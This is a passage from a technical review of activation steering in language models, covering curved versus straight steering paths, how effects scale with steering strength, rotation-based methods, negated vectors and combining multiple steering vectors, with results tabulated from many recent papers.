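They then tested whether models use the circles for arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table gives the number of correct answers:

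| Model | Days (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 correct answers for the days and 12 for the months. So GPT-2 has the circles but can't use them to do these sums.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear probe that maps the activation for the starting day onto a unit circle. They moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the new answer was on average 2.58 higher than that of the original answer. When they used the plane found by the sparse autoencoder instead, the average difference was 2.01.

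Averaging out the rest of the activation prevented other components from preserving information about the original day. The results therefore show that the plane is enough to determine the answer, but the model may normally rely on other components too.

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation off the circle, to distances between 0 and 2 from the centre. In Mistral, the day appeared to depend on the angle rather than the distance. If so, doubling Monday's distance from the centre still gives Monday, so this scaling is fairly harmless but doesn't double any effect. Crossing the centre is riskier, because a small movement there can change the angle a great deal. Points between two days on the circle can also carry meaning. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" produced activations shifted from Monday towards Tuesday.

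### Straight and curved paths between two values

Steering from Monday to Thursday can follow the straight line between them or the curve through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. Its four tasks asked for a weekday, a month, a letter or a person's age, with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?"

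For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 28. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through them in their known order. The curve was closed for days and months and open for letters and ages. To compare the curve with a straight line between the same two endpoints, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along one route or the other.

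Along the curve, probability moved from each value to its neighbour. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that aren't adjacent, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

To measure how unusual these predictions were, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's average predictions without steering. They measured how far each steered prediction p was from the nearest point q on that curve, using

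distance(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is 0 for identical predictions. Between a prediction that is certain of Monday and one split evenly between Monday and Tuesday, it is 0.35. The totals along the paths were lower for the curve in every task:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

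The curved path has a built-in advantage, however, because the researchers made it pass through the average activations for the values in between, and the average activation for Tuesday should make the model say "Tuesday". In a more informative test, Wurgaft and colleagues worked in the other direction. They searched for activations that would make the predictions change in the natural order, without using the activation curve to guide the search. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

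They also found the pattern outside ordinary word lists. In one experiment, prompts taught a language model an arbitrary 5 × 5 grid of words, and steering along the fitted surface changed a word's row or column separately. In another, a small network predicted video frames of a car on a hill. Steering along the straight path made the car blurred or its position ambiguous partway along, while steering along the curved path moved it smoothly uphill.

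A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage of the fitted curve. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, used the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their third method learns a distance between activations from the differences between the model's predictions, then finds the shortest path under that distance. It needs a list of possible answers but not their order. Again, lower scores mean more natural predictions:

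| Task | Straight path | Fitted curve | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

Neither the straight path nor the fitted curve changed the model's predictions much in this comparison. In the test on days of the week, a day was the most likely next word at only 4% to 5% of the points along either path. A method that hardly changes the predictions can look natural for that reason alone, so the similar scores don't show whether the curve is better.

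The learned-distance method also can't be compared fairly with the other two, because it replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation while they changed only a 64-dimensional part. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Running all three methods on the full activation would separate the effect of the path from the effect of replacing more of the activation.

### Changing a mean without changing the spread

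Numbers let us see exactly what a straight path distorts. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and found that the average activations lay on a curve. They then steered last-layer activations from the distribution with mean 300 towards the one with mean 700. When they steered along a straight line, the predicted distribution was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along a fitted curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

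This failure is more puzzling than it looks, because the final logits are linear in the normalised activation. If we ignore normalisation, the halfway point averages the two sets of logits. For exact normal distributions, that gives

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 · 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 · 100²) − 2

The softmax cancels the constant −2, leaving a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, so the straight path would work perfectly.

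The extra width must therefore come from the normalisation or from differences between the model's predictions and exact bell curves. These differences matter even for very unlikely numbers. When the mean is 300, the log-probability of 700 is 8 below the peak on an exact bell curve. Suppose it is only 4 below in the model's prediction, and the same is true of 300 when the mean is 700. The average of the two log-probabilities, relative to the peak, is then −2 at 300, 500 and 700, so the averaged prediction has no peak at 500.

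The model sometimes makes wide predictions on its own. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The straight path is a poor way to change the mean alone, even if it passes through predictions the model might make when uncertain.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that they could not reconstruct the activations for different combinations of mean and spread by adding a shift for the mean to a shift for the spread. They tested only numerical lists, where the intended prediction is known exactly.

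### Traits and personas

Behaviours such as seeking power have no obvious sequence of intermediate values like the days between Monday and Thursday. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) does not need such a sequence. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which gives each activation new coordinates that can depend on products of its entries, so a curve in the original space can become straight in the new one. The method adds a steering vector in the new coordinates, converts the result approximately back to the original space, and restores the part of the activation that the coordinates left out.

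The first test used artificial data, with two classes placed on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. Only the curvature and the steering strength varied. At low curvature, straight and curved steering performed about equally well. At high curvature, straight steering pushed points far from the sphere, while curved steering kept them much closer.

The results for language models were more mixed. For the first four behaviours below, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For the last four, they are increases in a trait score out of 100, assigned by another model.

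| Behaviour or trait | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Seeking wealth | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Seeking power | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
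| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons and straight steering in 5. Curved steering also changes the size and direction of the intervention from one activation to the next, which Raval and colleagues consider one of its advantages. But because of this, a comparison with a single fixed vector can't separate the benefit of following a curve from the benefit of adapting to each input. The artificial data are better evidence about curvature because the researchers controlled it directly.

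Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, tried to predict where a curved path would help. They gave three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about 2,000 personas to play, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict. For each persona, they averaged the activations over 40 questions and subtracted a neutral baseline. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and defined the curved distance between two personas as the length of the shortest route along these links. A link counts as longer if it runs in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ.

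The ratio of curved to straight distance predicted how much curved steering helped. Among pairs in the top quarter by this ratio, curved steering produced more consistent personas partway along the path. In Llama 3.1 8B, a score for the similarity of a persona's replies was 0.58 with straight steering and 0.72 with curved steering. Among pairs in the bottom quarter, all the methods performed about equally well. The researchers recommend curved steering when the ratio is above 1.2, as it was for about 60% of random pairs.

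Repetitive replies would also score well on similarity, but human raters preferred the curved method too. They rated its dialogues 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness on average, compared with 3.41 for straight steering.

Xu and colleagues tested two comparison paths on the pairs with high ratios. Rotating one persona vector into the other, which avoids the shortening at the midpoint of a straight line, scored only 0.60 in Llama, so changes in length explain little of the gain. A curved path that weighted all directions equally scored 0.65, so about half of the improvement came from following regions with many personas and the rest from weighting the directions.

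The ratio depends on how the points are sampled as well as on curvature, because a route through scattered points has to zigzag and is longer than a straight line even in a flat region. Differences in curvature between types of persona remained when the researchers compared regions of similar density. Uneven sampling is therefore a less likely explanation for those differences, but a ratio of 1.2 still isn't a universal threshold.

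### When a straight line is good enough

On the weekday circle, the ratio depends on how far apart the days are:

| Days apart | Straight distance | Distance along the circle | Ratio | Distance of the straight midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 1.38 | 0.22 |

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Tuesday stays close to the circle, while the one from Monday to Thursday passes near the centre. For an arc of angle θ (in radians) on a circle of radius 1, the largest gap between the arc and the straight line is 1 − cos(θ/2), or about θ²/8 when θ is small. Halving the arc reduces the gap to about a quarter, so a series of short straight steps can approximate a curved path. But each step needs a different steering vector, so a vector that works for one short step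 may not work when scaled up.

Some concepts may curve so little over the range people steer that a fixed vector is adequate. This is the strongest defence of ordinary steering, and the results for personas support it, since the curved method offered no clear benefit where the ratio was low.

Curvature also matters less when only the endpoint is important. A straight line from Monday to Thursday ends at Thursday, even if the points in between lie off the curve. Curvature becomes a problem when someone halves the steering strength expecting half the effect, steers past the endpoint, or applies the same vector from a different starting day.

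A curve is compatible with some versions of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and dispute only the claim that every feature has a single dimension. A linear probe can read both coordinates of the circle, and a rotation can move a representation from one day of the week to another. Researchers can use the subspace to locate the concept, but they need the curve to know which points in that subspace represent days.

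Finding the curve takes more data than contrastive activation addition, which uses hundreds of prompt pairs. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each attribute, and their method also adds computation for every token the model produces. Xu and colleagues needed about 80,000 responses from each model, though they could reuse the result for any pair of personas. Oozeer and colleagues used about 1,000 activations per task, but the weekday activations came from only 49 distinct questions, each worded 21 ways.

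The method of Wurgaft and colleagues has a different limitation. It requires knowing all the values of the concept and their order before fitting the curve. This is easy for days and ages, but it isn't clear what the intermediate values would be for refusal or sycophancy, and the researchers leave such concepts to future work.

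## Does doubling a steering vector double its effect?

The answer depends on the strength and on what one measures. The table shows what doubling the strength does to four common measurements:

| Measurement | Small strengths | Moderate strengths | Very large strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of one answer over another | change doubles | change roughly doubles, within a limited range | no further change |
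| Probability of a single word | change roughly doubles | often passes a peak and falls | no further change |
| Presence of the concept in the text | change roughly doubles | follows an S-shaped curve | levels off, often in degenerate text |
| Loss on ordinary text | increase quadruples | increase slows down | levels off, well above normal |

The first three entries for small strengths follow from the Taylor expansion for small vectors. The rest come from a simplified model with an exact solution, a limit that holds for real transformers, and experiments.

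### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the curves for a very simple language model. They made these assumptions:

- Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- Every context contains tokens from one concept only.
- A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
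- The model stores a vector h for each context and computes the logits as Wh, with no layers or normalisation in between.
- The model's probabilities match the training data exactly.

The steering vector v is a difference of means between contexts with and without the target concept, though real contexts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words.

Because the logits are linear in h, adding αv multiplies each token's probability by a factor that is exponential in α:

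P(z | α) = P(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ P(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after contexts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after the other contexts. The log-odds of z over z′ therefore change by α(M(z) − M(z′)). This change is proportional to α, so doubling α exactly doubles it.

Suppose a vocabulary has two words for joy and two for sorrow:

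| Word | Probability after a sorrowful text | Probability after a joyful text | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| happy | 0.09 | 0.70 | 2.05 |
| gloomy | 0.30 | 0.04 | −2.01 |
| sad | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |

Steering a sorrowful text towards joy then gives these probabilities:

| Strength | ecstatic | happy | gloomy | sad | Both joyful words | Log-odds of "ecstatic" over "happy" |
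|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | −1.72 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The log-odds in the last column rise by 0.94 with each unit of strength. The probability of "happy" rises to 0.71 just above a strength of 1 and then falls, even though "happy" is a word for the target concept. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the current distribution. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, which raises the average until it exceeds the M of every token except the highest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token has a single peak, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. In this example,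 "gloomy", which is outside the concept, peaks at a strength of about −0.2.

The combined probability of the two joyful words follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. It rises by 0.40 over each of the first two half-units of strength and by only 0.10 over the next whole unit. The log-odds of this combined probability are almost linear, rising by 4.39 over the first unit and 4.53 over the second. They are not exactly linear because their slope is the average M of the joyful words minus the average M of the others, and steering changes both averages.

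Concepts that contain neither the highest nor the lowest M eventually lose all their probability. (The paper's commentary describes them as returning to their unsteered probability, but its theorem gives a limit of zero.) This loss is compatible with the theorem of Park and colleagues, which concerns only the odds within a pair of words.

General quality behaves differently from the start. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, the model's average loss on its training text, and find that for small α

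increase in loss ≈ ½ · (average variance of M) · α²

The variance is over tokens drawn from the model's unsteered predictions, averaged over contexts. The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. For the sorrowful text above, the loss rises by 0.0023 at a strength of 0.05 and by 0.0097 at 0.1, about four times as much. Small amounts of steering therefore raise the loss only slightly, but each further increase of the same size raises it more than the last. The formula applies only near zero. Between strengths of 1 and 2, the increase in loss grows by a factor of 3.3 instead of 4.

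### Why a very large push erases the prompt

In a real transformer, the residual stream carries αv from the steered layer to the end, and the logits are

y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

Here h is the unsteered activation at the steered layer, LN is the final normalisation, and W is the unembedding matrix. R(α) is the sum of the updates that later layers compute from the steered activations.

R(α) can change with α in complicated ways, but it can't grow without limit. Each attention or feed-forward layer normalises its input first, so it receives vectors of bounded length however large α becomes. An attention head takes a weighted average of bounded vectors, and a feed-forward layer maps bounded inputs to bounded outputs. R(α) is the sum of these outputs over a fixed number of layers, so it stays bounded as α grows.

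Dividing the input of RMSNorm by a positive α does not change its output, so

LN(h + αv + R(α)) = LN(v + (h + R(α))/α)

As α grows, the fraction shrinks to zero and the logits approach LN(v)Wᵀ. For negative α, dividing by |α| gives the limit LN(−v)Wᵀ. The argument requires v to be nonzero and, for LayerNorm, to have entries that are not all equal.

Neither limit contains h, so the prompt no longer affects the next word. Doubling an already very large vector changes almost nothing, and the loss levels off because the model makes the same prediction after every text. The first limit is also the quantity C(v) that Billa used to predict which words a steering vector would promote. C(v) exactly describes the model's output at very large strengths, which helps explain why it identifies the right words.

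### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models in between. They built vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, usually from 500 generated texts with the concept and 500 without it.

Single tokens mostly behaved as predicted. Of the eight most likely tokens at a strength of 200, most had already peaked in probability and fallen, while a few were still rising. With the joy vector, the likely words at that strength included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The theory was less successful at identifying which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens had the most extreme values of M when steering at the last layer, but generally not at intermediate layers.

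The loss on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, as predicted. It then levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as the strength of the evil vector increased.

The S-shaped curve for the concept as a whole was less reliable, and the researchers describe that prediction as "more often true than false". They sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. The curve failed in several ways:

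- At some strengths, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and displaced words for the concept.
- In Gemma 3 1B, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which created a false early rise and then a dip. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of it.
- Steering in early layers gave erratic curves.
- Lying gave messier curves than joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.

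The judge's instructions were also to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A high score can therefore mean that the text is about joy or that it merely repeats "happiness", so the plateau of this curve is evidence of successful steering only if someone also checks the quality of the text.

### How far the log-odds stay linear

Yes-or-no questions need no judge, because researchers can read the probabilities of both answers directly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements and measured how often its answers matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They varied the steering strength α and the number N of example answers in the prompt, which ranged from 0 to 128.

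Their model comes from Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds of a hypothesis are its log prior odds plus a term for the evidence. They propose that examples supply evidence for the persona, while steering shifts its prior odds:

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + aα + γN^(1−k)

The constant b sets the starting point, a sets the effect of steering, and γ and k set the effect of examples. Each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

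The probability followed the expected S-shaped curve at strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two forms of moral nihilism. It changed roughly linearly between −1 and 1, and more slowly outside that range. After fitting the four constants, the researchers predicted the model's average probabilities at strengths left out of the fit, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results. The correlations were 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini.

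The formula also predicts how many examples steering can replace. The persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative when the log-odds pass zero. The predicted and observed numbers of examples at that point had a correlation of 0.97.

These results are strong, but they are averages over many prompts, and the researchers fitted the formula only over strengths where the effect kept moving in one direction. The formula does not predict where that range ends. In tests at strengths up to 10, the average probability drifted back towards 0.5 beyond that range, even with many examples in the prompt.

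The large-strength limit explains that figure. If the model gives "Yes" the same probability q after every question, it matches the persona with probability q on the half of the questions where "Yes" is the matching answer and 1 − q on the other half. The average is 0.5 for any q.

The shape of the curve also affects how to compare steering across settings. A common score for "steerability" is the slope of a straight line fitted to the effects at several strengths. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) finds that effects in its own data are not proportional to strength, and notes that the slope depends on which strengths are tested and shrinks near a ceiling. It instead measures how much more strength one setting needs than another for the same effect, which is the horizontal shift between their curves.

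### Adding a vector changes an angle and a length

Part of the levelling off is plain geometry. Take an activation h = (0, 4) and a steering vector v = (3, 0), which are at right angles:

| Strength | Steered activation | Length | Angle turned towards v | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 4) | 4.0 | 0° | (0, 1.41) |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 37° | (0.85, 1.13) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 56° | (1.18, 0.78) |
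| 10 | (30, 4) | 30.3 | 82° | (1.40, 0.19) |

The first unit of strength turns the activation by 37 degrees, the second by 19, and the next eight by only 26 in total. No strength can turn it by more than 90 degrees here, but its length keeps growing almost in proportion to α. The next layer normalises its input, so it responds to the normalised activation in the last column, which approaches (1.41, 0) as α grows.

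The angle also depends on the starting activation, which is one reason the same α can have different effects on different inputs. If h were (0, 8), a strength of 1 would turn it by only 21 degrees.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two changes. They describe an activation by its length r and its cosine similarity γ with the steering direction. If s is the steering direction and w the perpendicular direction in which the rest of the activation points, both scaled to length 1, then

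h = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) w)

This allows γ and r to change independently. In the example above, raising γ from 0 to 0.6 at constant length gives (2.4, 3.2), while ordinary addition reaches the same γ at (3, 4).

To find out whether an activation's angle or its length carries information about a concept, they first trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The information about these concepts is in the angle, since probes on activations scaled to length 1 did about as well as probes on the original activations, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing.

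In their next experiments, however, lengthening the activation improved steering. At γ = 0.7, steering at the original length greatly increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Making the steered activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the target concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. Normalisation complicates this explanation because it gives the next layer the same input at either length. Length instead changes the effect of later updates, which turn a long activation less than a short one. The experiments do not show why that should help.

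They steered each model at one layer, three-quarters of the way through. The largest increase in length they tried was 20%, so the best length might be greater still.

### Rotation instead of addition

If steering works mainly by changing the activation's angle, one can set that angle directly. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation within a fixed plane that contains the concept's direction and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. It keeps the activation's length constant on the grounds that the model will normalise the activation anyway. The angle is a clearer scale than α because 40 degrees is always twice the rotation of 20 degrees, whereas further increases in α rotate the activation less and less as it approaches the concept's direction. The effect on behaviour can still be non-linear. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) relates addition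 and directional ablation to rotation. Addition resembles a rotation through a small angle if the length is held fixed, and ablation corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees from the concept.

Ghasemi and colleagues also point out that rotating an activation within a fixed plane can redirect its component in that plane but can't lengthen it. For example, rotating (0.1, 0, 5) in the plane of the first two entries can never make the first entry larger than 0.1, whereas adding (3, 0, 0) makes it 3.1. Their method therefore offers a small additive boost after the rotation.

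*Selective Steering* (2026) keeps the fixed plane but rotates activations only at layers where examples with and without the concept fall on opposite sides of zero along the chosen direction. Spherical Steering (You et al., 2026) instead rotates each activation in the plane that contains both the activation and the concept's direction. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), it also uses a gate to rotate only activations that lean far enough towards the opposite of the concept.

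There is some evidence that rotating activations works better than adding a vector to them. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that spherical rotation defended models against harmful prompts better than a matched additive update. Aparin and Gaintseva got the best scores on the target concepts by rotating each activation to γ = 0.5. At higher γ, however, addition that reached the same angle preserved fluency and general knowledge better than rotation.

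The gate makes some other comparisons hard to interpret. It could also help ordinary addition, so an improvement from gated rotation isn't necessarily due to the rotation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used gated rotation without running an ungated version, and warns that some of its results mix the effect of rotating with the effect of choosing when to rotate.

### When does −v produce the opposite behaviour?

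In the simplified model, negating the strength exactly reverses every change in log-odds. The effect on the text depends on the examples used to build v. If the negative examples express the opposite concept, −v is the steering vector for that opposite. If they are random texts, −v is built to point from the concept towards random text, not towards an opposite. At a strength of −200, none of the tokens that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tracked was related to the steered concept, so the vectors had suppressed the concept but had not necessarily replaced it with an opposite.

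The large-strength limit shows why. RMSNorm maps −v to the negative of its output for v, so the limiting logits for −v are those for v with the signs reversed. The most likely token for −v is therefore the one that v suppresses most. For a joy vector, that could be "misery" or a fragment of computer code.

Equal and opposite changes in log-odds also produce unequal changes in probability unless the starting probability is 50%. If an answer has a probability of 10%, adding 2 to its log-odds raises the probability to 45%, a gain of 35 percentage points, while subtracting 2 lowers it to 1.5%, a loss of 8.5 points.

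Other asymmetries are harder to explain this way. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used calm and stormy passages from the novella *Typhoon* as openings and steered the continuations in both directions. Turning calm into storm was easy, but the reverse was harder. Each test began with a passage opposite to the steering target, so the difference doesn't come from starting at only one end of the scale.

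Adding −v sometimes promotes the concept that v was meant to promote. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors from the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of these vectors separated examples with and without a concept very well, yet adding them consistently suppressed the concept and subtracting them promoted it.

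A linear response can produce this inversion. Suppose a behaviour depends on f = 2y − x, where x and y are both 1 in texts with the concept and 0 in other texts. Then f is 1 with the concept and 0 without it, and x alone identifies the concept perfectly. But adding 1 to x while y stays the same lowers f by 1. Doubling the change in x doubles the effect, and reversing it reverses the effect, but the sign is the opposite of what we would expect from the examples.

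Torop and colleagues detected inverted vectors without generating any text. They steered one head and checked how this affected later heads that also separate the examples. Ordinary vectors tended to move those heads towards the concept, while inverted ones tended to move them away. The researchers treat this as a symptom of inversion rather than an explanation for it. Reversing the sign of the vectors identified this way improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

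## Can two steering vectors be added together?

Two steering vectors can sometimes be added together, but published results conflict, partly because researchers combine vectors in different ways. Some add several vectors at one layer, some average them first, and some add each vector at a different layer. Even when the effects add perfectly, a combination can work less well than expected, because each vector may also change the behaviour the other is meant to control.

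### Early results

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) tests difference-of-means vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: opposing immigration, agreeableness, seeking wealth, political sycophancy, and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). Every vector except the one for sycophancy worked when used alone. The researchers then merged all five into one vector by summing or averaging them, with or without first multiplying each by its best strength. They either added or subtracted the result at layer 15, which made eight variants in total.

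Merging steering vectors was largely unsuccessful. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction, and wealth seeking barely changed under any recipe. Adding the merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration, and subtracting it made the model more opposed. Some recipes made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

Half of these recipes average the five vectors, which applies each at a fifth of its strength, so they could not have kept the full effects. Overlap between the immigration vector and the other four could explain the reversed effect on immigration, but averaging can't.

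The researchers also added each vector at a different layer, from layer 11 to layer 15. The effects on myopia and wealth seeking were then about as large as with single vectors, while the effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) chose separate layers for their vectors because of this result. They steered Phi-3 for two instructions at once, adding each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. One test combined output format with length, and the other combined lowercase text with avoiding a given word. The model followed both instructions more often in both tests. To make the model avoid a word, they subtracted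 the vector for including it, because a vector built from instructions to avoid the word had made the word more likely to appear.

These successes are not evidence about summing vectors at one layer. The layers between the two additions respond to the first vector alone, even though the residual stream carries it forward and the activation at the second layer contains both. Using separate layers also lets researchers put each vector where it works best, which may account for some of the improvement.

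### Language, brevity and refusal

Kang and colleagues ran a larger test on two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (14 and 32 billion). They made vectors for answering in each of nine languages other than English, for answering concisely, and for refusing less often. The language vectors worked best in early layers, and the other two worked best nearer the middle. In the smaller Llama model, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the others at layer 14.

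They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its success on each attribute and the relevance of the answers. A high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another, since the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is only 0.18. They compared the vectors with written instructions asking for the same things:

| Combination | Average score compared with prompting |
|---|---|
| Language and reduced refusal | higher in all four models |
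| Language and conciseness | generally lower |
| All three | higher in all four models, but varied more between languages |

The cosine similarities between the three kinds of vector were close to zero at most depths, except for a slight positive similarity between language and conciseness in late layers. Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to combine well, which would explain why combining language and conciseness worked less well.

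Three attributes give only three pairs, which differ in more than their angles. Both combinations that beat prompting included reduced refusal, and the prompted models often refused anyway, so prompting was a weaker baseline there. Runs with conciseness allowed up to 512 new tokens, while the others stopped at 64 and so had fewer tokens in which the text could go wrong. The similarity between language and conciseness also appeared in late layers, where the researchers added neither vector.

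Kang and colleagues offer some further evidence from individual languages, which they call preliminary. In the larger Qwen model, adding the refusal vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors were most similar to the refusal vector in late layers. But the nine languages are not independent tests, because their vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.6 to 1 with one another in early layers.

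The three-way runs summed the conciseness and refusal vectors at a single layer in each model. The three-way combination beat prompting, so summing at one layer doesn't always fail. But a comparison with prompting can't establish whether the effects added. That requires the interaction term, which compares the joint effect with the effects of each vector alone.

### From one vector to four

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared several rules for combining vectors. They worked with writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each style, they first looked for the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 out of 100 or above. They then tried four rules:

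- **Orthogonalised:** remove the second vector's component along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer and tuned strength.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its tuned strength and average the results.
- **Unit norm:** scale every vector to length 1, average them, and multiply by one shared strength.

The table shows the results for two vectors. Another model scored out of 100 how strongly each style was expressed. "Change" compares a style's score when the vectors are combined with its score when its vector is used alone.

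| Rule | Qwen: expression | Change | Coherence | Llama: expression | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

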